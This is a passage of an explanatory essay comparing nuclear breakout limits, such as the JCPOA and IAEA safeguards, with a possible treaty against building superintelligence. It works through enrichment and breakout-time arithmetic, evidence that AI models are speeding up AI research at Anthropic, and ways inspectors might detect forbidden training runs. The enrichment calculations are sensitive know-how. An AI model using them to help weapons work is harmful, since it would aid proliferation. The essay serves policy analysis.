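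This is zero for an even mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. An enrichment plant takes in feed and turns out an enriched product and a depleted waste, called tails. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in, as SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* explains:

SWU = *P* × *V*(*x*P) + *T* × *V*(*x*T) − *F* × *V*(*x*F)

Here *P*, *T* and *F* are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and *x*P, *x*T and *x*F are their shares of uranium-235. For example, a plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails needs 8.2 kg of natural uranium to make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%. The work required is 3.028 + (7.20 × 5.771) − (8.20 × 4.869), or about 4.7 SWU.

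The table below applies the formula to one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, which is the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. It assumes that natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235 and that the first step leaves 0.3% in the tails. It also assumes that each later step produces tails at the natural level, which the operator can feed back into the first step. The last column assumes 5,060 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges, each doing 0.9 SWU a year.

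| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0% | 6,100 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 73% | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | Just under 4 months |
| 20% | 92% | 129 kg | 430 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 98% | 42 kg | 114 SWU | 9 days |

Most of the work comes early because enrichment mostly consists of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment 26 are left, and at 20% only four. The shares of work depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the first tails. If the tails contain 0.2%, the share done by the time uranium reaches 3.67% rises to 77%, and if they contain 0.4%, it falls to 69%.

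Nuclear rules allow a country to do most of the enrichment work for a bomb. A country with enough reactor fuel has done about three-quarters of that work, and one with enough 20% uranium has done nine-tenths.

### How the agreement with Iran bought a year

The JCPOA's negotiators got their year's warning by limiting Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges as well as its enrichment level. Before the agreement, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and 10,000 kg of enriched uranium, according to a summary by Senator Manchin's office. It had to cut these to 6,104 centrifuges and 300 kg. Only 5,060 of the remaining centrifuges could enrich uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015).

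The breakout sum for a country at all of these limits has three steps.

1. The permitted stock was 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67%, that is enough for 6.7 kg of weapons-grade uranium, about a quarter of what one bomb needs by the IAEA's measure. Enriching it the rest of the way takes about 350 SWU.
2. The other 21.1 kg has to start from natural uranium, at 193 SWU for each kilogram. That takes about 4,060 SWU.
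3. The total is about 4,400 SWU. The 5,060 centrifuges together do about 4,550 SWU a year, so the job takes between eleven and twelve months.

Each limit depended on the others. The table shows how long Iran would have needed if the agreement had left out just one of them.

| Limit | Planned duration | Time to one bomb's worth of uranium without it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment to 3.67% | 15 years | 5 weeks, if the permitted stock were all at 20% |
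| Stock of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride | 15 years | Just under 4 months, with about 1,240 kg or more in stock |
| 5,060 centrifuges enriching | 10 years | 3 months, with all 19,000 machines running |
| First-generation centrifuges only | 10 years | 2 to 4 months, with machines three to five times as powerful |

The limits on enrichment level and stockpile were set for fifteen years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The limits on centrifuges were shorter, and the US government promised a breakout time of at least one year only "for ten years", according to a summary of the deal's parameters quoted in The Times of Israel's *Tehran will start using fastest centrifuges on day deal takes effect*.

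After that, Iran could have expanded gradually. The agreement's text, published in USIP's *The Final Deal*, limited centrifuge research for the first eight years and let Iran begin phasing out its old machines after ten. A confidential plan, which the Associated Press obtained, covered the programme's growth from year 9 to year 13. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) argued that the plan should never have been secret. Iran expected to have a few thousand advanced centrifuges by the end of year 13. Three thousand machines, each four times as powerful as the old type, would have cut the breakout time to about five months, even with the limits on enrichment level and stockpile still in force.

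The negotiators knew that counting centrifuges would reveal little about enrichment capacity once the machines improved. Under the EU diplomatic service's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (EEAS, 2016), technicians would measure each centrifuge type's output in separative work units (SWU), and officials would use the results to calculate Iran's total capacity in years 11 to 13 of the agreement. The agreement collapsed before that period began.

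### What the breakout sum leaves out

Other governments would have had more than a year before Iran could build a bomb, because the one-year figure covers only the separative work. Iran would still have had to turn the material into a weapon. The calculation also assumes that every centrifuge runs without a fault, that reconnecting the cascades causes no delay, and that no uranium is lost during enrichment.

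Other omissions make the estimated time too long. Iran could have restarted the roughly 1,000 centrifuges it was allowed to keep but not use for enrichment, which would have cut the time to under ten months if they worked as well as the rest. It could also have brought back machines from storage. With plenty of natural uranium, it could have left 0.4% uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.3%, reducing the total to about 3,900 SWU, or ten months' work. Secret plants would have made the estimate irrelevant, and even an accurate estimate would have helped only if inspectors noticed a breakout near its start.

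The one-year figure was therefore an estimate for one route under stated conditions, but people on every side could check it and see how changing any of the limits would affect it. No AI proposal has a comparable calculation behind it.

### A compute margin that shrinks

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the remaining separative work would be the extra training compute needed to get from a permitted model to a forbidden one. To see how this margin changes over time, suppose that, with present methods, superintelligence takes 100 times as much training compute as human-level AI. Nobody knows the true ratio, which could be 3 or 10,000.

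Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. If they reduce it by a factor *g* each year, a margin of *M* lasts for

*t* = ln *M* / ln *g* years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold margin closes in about 2.6 years (ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.57). At the threefold rate that MIRI cites for its draft treaty, it closes in 4.2 years.

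At the sixfold rate, making the margin ten times larger adds only 1.3 years. Governments could lower the cap to keep pace, but after ten years of sixfold gains they would have to cut it by a factor of about 60 million. A cap that began at 10^26 FLOP would end below 2 × 10^18.

Enrichment technology has also improved enormously since the 1940s, and better centrifuges shorten a breakout by supplying separative work faster. The amount of work stays the same, and anyone who knows a country's machines can recalculate the time. A better AI algorithm reduces the work itself. It also applies to chips that a country already has, whereas Iran would have had to build and install its better centrifuges first.

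There is good reason to doubt that sixfold gains would continue under a treaty. Researchers made the past gains while companies were spending more on experiments every year, and Kaplan regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for that research. A treaty that restricted experiments as well as the largest training runs would slow the search for better algorithms. How much it would slow the search depends on whether people or AI systems are doing the research.

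### Permitted systems that do the research

A stock of low-enriched uranium gives a country more feed but does not make its centrifuges run faster. A human-level AI can do the work of an AI researcher almost by definition, so it would be able to help people build superintelligence. This is the largest difference between the two cases, and it makes the breakout time for AI depend on how capable the permitted systems are as researchers and how many copies a developer can run.

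AI already does some of this work. In the CORE-Bench test, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The company also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

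Neither test shows how much faster the company as a whole works. Writing code is only one part of research, and a developer whose code runs 52 times as fast may still spend the week waiting for an experiment to finish. The tests are also nearing the limit of what they can measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

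Companies' internal figures bear more directly on the question but are hard to interpret. Anthropic disclosed that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put that number into several standard economic models. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every model implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

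Surveys give a similar range. In one by METR (2026), people estimated that AI tools had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and about three times as fast. METR expects answers about speed to overstate the gain in value, and it suspects that even the lower figures may be too high. When Anthropic used a staff survey in February 2026 to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, METR (2026) replied that the survey was too small and too crude to support that conclusion, though it agreed with it on other grounds. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

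### What METR found at Anthropic

Measuring the pace of progress directly avoids some of these problems. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, including its training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published the results on 5 November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

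METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no shortage of compute, data or anything else that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might do so soon.

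The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. A model might be improving twice as fast at those tasks but much less at choosing which research problem to work on.

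Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the material METR's staff had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could report its main conclusions freely, but it worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

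### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains something close to an official definition of dangerous research automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. The other is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline rate. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

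Anthropic's position changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

- In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.
- In an amended prospectus of 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

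A day before that last filing, Anthropic released documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. That judgment covers only one model, so it is compatible with the filing, which concerns where the company thinks its research is heading.

The August figure had been close to the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of that report was just under two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the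 threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

Even with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, specialists could not agree whether the company had crossed a line it had written. An inspector who measures 1.97% enrichment can tell that it is below a 2% limit. Anthropic had good reason to use forecasts, because tests of finished models show how fast research was going some months earlier. But it has not published the forecasts, so nobody outside can check the decision, and a treaty that relied on a similar test would have to force companies to show their forecasts to inspectors.

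### Reasons for doubt

After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor about a year later and has been steady since. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same one-off benefit later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 jump, because agents were not good enough then.

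This is a serious objection, because a one-off gain would raise the pace only once, and the breakout time would not keep shrinking. It is hard to test from the public record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), accepts that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out because they show progress continuing to speed up. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss also fits poorly with nostalgebraist's account, because reinforcement learning does not affect that figure. However, the figure comes from a different company, and something other than AI assistance could have caused the fall.

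Commercial interest is another reason for caution, though it is not obvious in which direction it would bias the evidence. A company about to sell shares might want investors to believe that its products improve themselves, but it might also prefer regulators not to notice. METR accepts no payment for such work, although the companies give it free use of their models. Wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the result, because METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

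On balance, the evidence suggests that AI is causing some acceleration, probably well above what Greenblatt predicted. The public evidence that this acceleration is compounding is much weaker.

### What faster research would do to breakout time

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra interprets the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, and calculates how much AI must be helping each researcher for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

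Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and researchers improve only the efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If compute used to supply between a third and a half of progress, efficiency would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and how much of it comes from AI.

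The search for better algorithms needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling or tripling the rate of progress takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because researchers who work faster also use up the easier ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, since people tend to overestimate such gains and the formula is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, the same acceleration would take only about 3 to 5 times as much labour, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

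Cotra worries that better models would speed up researchers further, who would then produce better models sooner. Suppose the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence equals four years of progress at the old rate. At a steady double pace, a developer would cross it in two years. If the pace started at double and doubled again after each year's worth of progress, the four stages would take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or about eleven months in total. These numbers are only illustrative, and diminishing returns could stop this feedback at any stage. But negotiators who wanted a year's warning would have to know which pattern applied, and at present nobody does.

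The same formula suggests that a treaty could control experiment compute. If AI gives a company ten times as much research labour, cutting its experiment compute to a tenth would bring discovery back to the old rate. Such a cut would be the closest equivalent in AI to the limit on Iran's centrifuges. Governments would have to limit the total compute used for research, because a developer could stay under a cap on the size of any single training run and still run thousands of small experiments.

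Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would also require keeping civilian chips out of superintelligence research. A company that serves human-level AI to millions of customers needs enormous numbers of chips, and it could switch many of them to research at short notice. A large civilian enrichment plant poses the same problem, but switching from fuel to weapons material changes the enrichment level of the uranium it produces, while a data centre that switches from serving customers to running experiments could look much the same from outside.

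## Whether a crossing can be detected in time

Other governments' warning time is the breakout time minus the delay before somebody notices it. With monthly inspections, a one-year breakout leaves at least eleven months to respond. Iran's 5,060 old centrifuges would have needed five weeks to make one bomb's worth of material from uranium enriched to 20%, which leaves about a week. From uranium enriched to 60%, they would have needed nine days, so the whole breakout could happen between two inspections.

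### How safeguards work

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the safeguards required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty work. Operators keep accounts of the material in each part of a plant, and the government reports them to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors then check the accounts by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples for laboratory analysis. They also compare the building with the plans the government submitted, to look for unexplained rooms or alterations.

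Inspectors can't recount all the material on each visit, so they put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras. If the seals are intact and the footage shows that nobody touched the material, the previous count still holds.

According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, safeguards are meant to provide "timely detection" if a country diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. To decide what counts as timely, the IAEA estimates how long a country would need to turn each type of material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The table combines these estimates, from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, with the detection goals in the 2001 edition.

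| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

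The agency can relax these goals for a country once it concludes that the country has no hidden nuclear activities. The one-month goal is still in use. The IAEA (2026) reported reminding Iran of it at the end of July 2025, when a check of Iran's highly enriched uranium was already overdue because inspectors had lost access in June.

The estimates assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out the time to assemble the bomb. Even so, the detection goals for the most dangerous materials allow more time than the estimates do. A country with weapons-grade uranium metal might finish the parts in ten days, while inspectors aim to notice within a month. Safeguards on such material work mainly by making a government expect to be caught. Baker notes that critics consider the schedule outdated because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than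 older technology did. The agency partly makes up for this with short-notice visits to enrichment plants.

Inspectors also have to decide how much to measure. Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the contents of whole cans had gone missing, a loss of 25 kg would leave five cans empty. When inspectors open *n* cans at random, their chance of finding at least one empty can is roughly

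1 − (1 − *n*/100)^5

The agency aims for a 90% chance of detection with the most sensitive material, which means opening 37 cans. Its lower standard of 20% requires opening only five. In practice, inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a smaller sample.

IAEA verification is fairly cheap. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, and Baker puts its 2022 verification budget at about $150 million.

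### Hidden sites were the weak point

Baker finds no known case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared plant in about fifty years of these safeguards. The failures happened at undeclared sites.

Iraq came close to building a bomb while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Some of the secret work went on in buildings next to the ones they inspected, but the agency's job was to check what Iraq had declared. Other governments learned how far Iraq had got only after a US-led coalition defeated it in 1991.

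In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another inside a mountain at Fordow, a few days after Iran had admitted the plant's existence to the IAEA. Neither plant had started enriching uranium, so other governments had time to respond. But it was informants and intelligence agencies that found the plants, which did not show up in the accounts of Iran's declared material.

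Baker concludes that the IAEA still has no independent way of finding secret plants that is as thorough as its checks on declared ones. It depends on tips that intelligence agencies volunteer. Experts suggest this gap exists because the negotiators who wrote the standard safeguards agreement seem to have assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most countries could not build a complete fuel supply on their own. The negotiators also thought governments would refuse to let inspectors search widely.

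Inspectors can sometimes detect hidden nuclear work by checking the material a country has declared. When they first checked North Korea's declaration in the early 1990s, their measurements showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had reported. Diplomacy failed to stop the programme, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, more than a decade later.

Governments responded to the failure in Iraq by giving inspectors more authority. The Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, requires a country to report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and any nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at a day's notice. Subject to some conditions, they can also take environmental samples almost anywhere else in the country, for instance by wiping a surface with a cloth and testing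 the dust for uranium.

Each country decides separately whether to accept a protocol, and the checks take years. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remains in peaceful use, and it is still evaluating 63 other states that have a protocol in force.

Baker knows of no state that has built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under a protocol. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because few states are likely to have tried. Baker counts only Iran as pursuing a weapon under a protocol. Inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites there, and Iran struggled to explain them, but it is unclear how long after the work the inspectors found the particles.

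The JCPOA went further than the protocol by letting inspectors continuously monitor the workshops where Iran made centrifuges, its stores of surplus machines, and its uranium mines and mills. Iran also needed approval through a United Nations channel for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so inspectors who could account for both had a better chance of detecting such a plant. Iran agreed to apply the protocol indefinitely, but the other monitoring measures would have expired after 10 to 25 years.

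### Why governments accepted nuclear inspections

Inspectors can work only where governments admit them, and governments often refuse. Vaynman and Volpe, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that this depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely armies and the economy use it (integration). Distinguishability depends on how the equipment looks, how much of their development the two uses share, how armed forces deploy the weapons, and how quickly an owner could convert civilian equipment to military use.

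Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Close inspection of a deeply integrated technology reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. For example, an inspector checking a drone factory for one banned type might learn about all of an army's drones. Agreement is hardest when both problems occur together, because governments cannot risk the inspections that a treaty needs.

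Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes, which fall into four groups.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970 and early satellites: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

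The history of satellites illustrates the theory. In the 1960s American analysts could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 included no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't.

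Nuclear plants are hard to classify from outside, but the technology has few uses, and the plants usually stand apart from other military and industrial sites. When West German officials discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States in 1967, they worried that inspectors might steal commercial nuclear technology, but not that inspectors would learn other military secrets. They even saw an advantage in inspections, since Soviet leaders would have less reason to attack West Germany if they could check that it was not building a bomb.

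Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is limited because they judged each technology themselves and only two episodes fall in the most favourable group. They also left out technologies that support weapons without being weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. AI arguably belongs with these, so their conclusion about it goes beyond the cases they tested.

They expect AI to fall in the worst group. The signs of a system's purpose lie inside its code, and armies and companies are likely to use AI for almost everything. *The Manhattan Trap* has a narrower target, a project to build superintelligence, which has the advantage that no economy depends on one yet. A limit just below superintelligence would gradually erode that advantage, because it would let human-level AI spread through banks, ministries and armies. Inspectors looking for a forbidden project would then have to enter the data centres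 these institutions relied on.

### What inspectors would watch in AI

AI inspectors would start with chips, as nuclear inspectors start with uranium. MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.) would have governments locate existing chips through supply records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Officials would also track new chips from the factory, much as inspectors monitored centrifuge production under the JCPOA. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

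The 16-chip rule resembles the IAEA's significant quantity, because it defines an amount too small to worry about. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use half of that. Sixteen of them would therefore take about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10^15) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

A higher limit would be easier to police in this respect. If governments allowed training up to 10^26 FLOP, they could exempt clusters of 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million, and keep the same four-year margin. Under either limit, better algorithms would eventually make the exempted amount of computing power dangerous.

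Inspectors in a monitored data centre would have to determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuing physical access to the chips at first. Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might later allow fewer visits.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) outlines how the United States and China could tell each other in advance about any training run above an agreed size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, presents this as a way to give warning, which is a weaker bargain than a cap on capability.

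None of these methods directly measures what a model can do. Baker points out that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. Electricity use shows only that a data centre is busy. Inspectors would have to examine the training or test the resulting model to tell a superintelligence project from a permitted human-level one.

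### Catching a run before it ends

If crossing the limit takes one large training run, inspectors have only as long as the run lasts to detect it. Checking the records every 30 days would leave them at least 60 days to stop a forbidden 90-day run. If better chips or methods shortened the run to 30 days, they might learn of it only as it finished. Daley therefore wants chips to report on their use during training. The agreement would also need a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity and a scale of penalties, such as closer inspection or loss of market access.

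This deadline matters more than it does for uranium because a finished model is easy to copy. Daley writes that a system that detects a training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, which are stored as computer files. A trillion weights at one byte each would fit on a portable hard drive. If inspectors discover months late that 25 kg of uranium-235 is missing, governments can still demand it back and weigh it when it arrives, but a developer who deletes a forbidden model cannot prove that no copy remains.

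Control over chips would still help somewhat at that point, because anyone with a copy would need chips to run it, though far fewer than training required.

Detecting a crossing in time would be even harder if the limit were set just below superintelligence and permitted models were already close to it. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run if it is allowed to do more computation while it answers. Monitoring designed to catch large training runs would give no warning of these gains.

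### What monitoring gives away

Closer monitoring would speed up detection, but Daley argues it would also expose more secrets. Even summary reports, collected over many months, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. Governments would also have to consider what future AI systems might learn from the data they hand over now, because better analysis would help rivals spy as well as help inspectors catch violations.

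Daley describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears spying limits what it shares, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in other countries use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks would expose more secrets, so the government becomes even more reluctant to share.

The 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban had a similar problem. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

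Baker is more hopeful. In a study carried out mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, Baker takes the main objections governments might raise to AI inspections and looks for nuclear agreements that overcame similar ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and inspectors under the New START treaty counted warheads through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as governments already accept for inspecting nuclear plants, or less.

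This optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to verify how chips are used without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. Baker calls these "tall orders". Three years later, Daley still considers it conjecture that inspectors could separate evidence of compliance from a country's secrets when the other side is a capable state. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but this progress is far short of what a treaty would need.

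Baker's precedents are most convincing for finding and counting equipment, and less so for supervising what a data centre does, because a nuclear plant has few connections to the rest of the economy, while a data centre may hold the work of thousands of companies. An agreement that banned all large training runs could rely mostly on locating chips and confirming that nobody was using them for training. One that permitted training up to human level would need inspectors to examine the runs themselves, where Daley's objection is strongest.

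Baker also observes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors. They expanded to other declared plants during the 1960s, but inspectors did not get wide powers to look for hidden plants until the 1990s. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for a nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks that would be too long for AI. The IAEA could correct its mistake in Iraq because the war exposed the programme before Iraq had built a bomb.

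## Whether countries able to build the bomb have held back

Inspectors can warn other governments that a country has crossed a limit, but they cannot stop a country from crossing it. A limit therefore works only if most of the countries that could cross it choose not to.

In the early 1960s, few experts expected countries able to build the bomb to hold back. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it had the means. Robichaud's history in Asterisk also describes a secret 1963 study in which the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built one, but only China and Israel did so by 1973. South Africa later dismantled its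 six weapons. Nine countries have the bomb today, while about two dozen keep some latent capability.

According to Robichaud, most governments held back because they judged that the costs of the bomb outweighed the benefits. The great powers promised to protect allies that did without nuclear weapons, exporters restricted sensitive equipment, and governments that tried to build them risked sanctions or air strikes. A norm against acquiring nuclear weapons also developed, and Robichaud thinks it may have mattered more than the other factors. Japan is a good test of these explanations because it has had the means to build a bomb for about fifty years.

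### Japan's plutonium

At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), published by its Cabinet Office. About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France, where companies had reprocessed Japanese spent fuel under contract. At 8 kg per bomb, the amount the IAEA assumes a first bomb takes, the plutonium in Japan would be enough for about 1,240 bombs and the whole stock for about 5,550.

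Most of the plutonium in Japan is mixed with uranium in mixed-oxide (MOX) powder or fuel. To make a bomb, Japan would first have to separate the two chemically, but the IAEA estimates that such work takes only weeks.

Japan's policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific use for it, and since 2018 the government has also promised to reduce the stock. But Japan neither separated nor burned any plutonium in 2025, and the amount inside the country rose by 1.3 tonnes because France sent some back as reactor fuel. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected one power station, Takahama, to use about 0.7 tonnes in the fiscal year ending in March 2027. At that rate, the existing stock would last more than sixty years.

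In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use, having found no sign of diversion or undeclared work. The accounts are never exact, though. In 2025 the measured stock at Japan's reprocessing plants was 3.2 kg below the recorded figure. That is less than half of what a bomb needs, but the plants had recovered no plutonium that year. The Cabinet Office explains that such gaps can come from measurement errors or from material sticking to equipment.

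### The plant at Rokkasho

A much larger plant is due to open at Rokkasho, in northern Japan. At its design capacity it would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*). An accounting error of just 1% would be 66 kg a year, enough for eight bombs. Inspectors have other checks besides the accounts, but other governments' confidence in the plant would still depend partly on trusting Japan's intentions.

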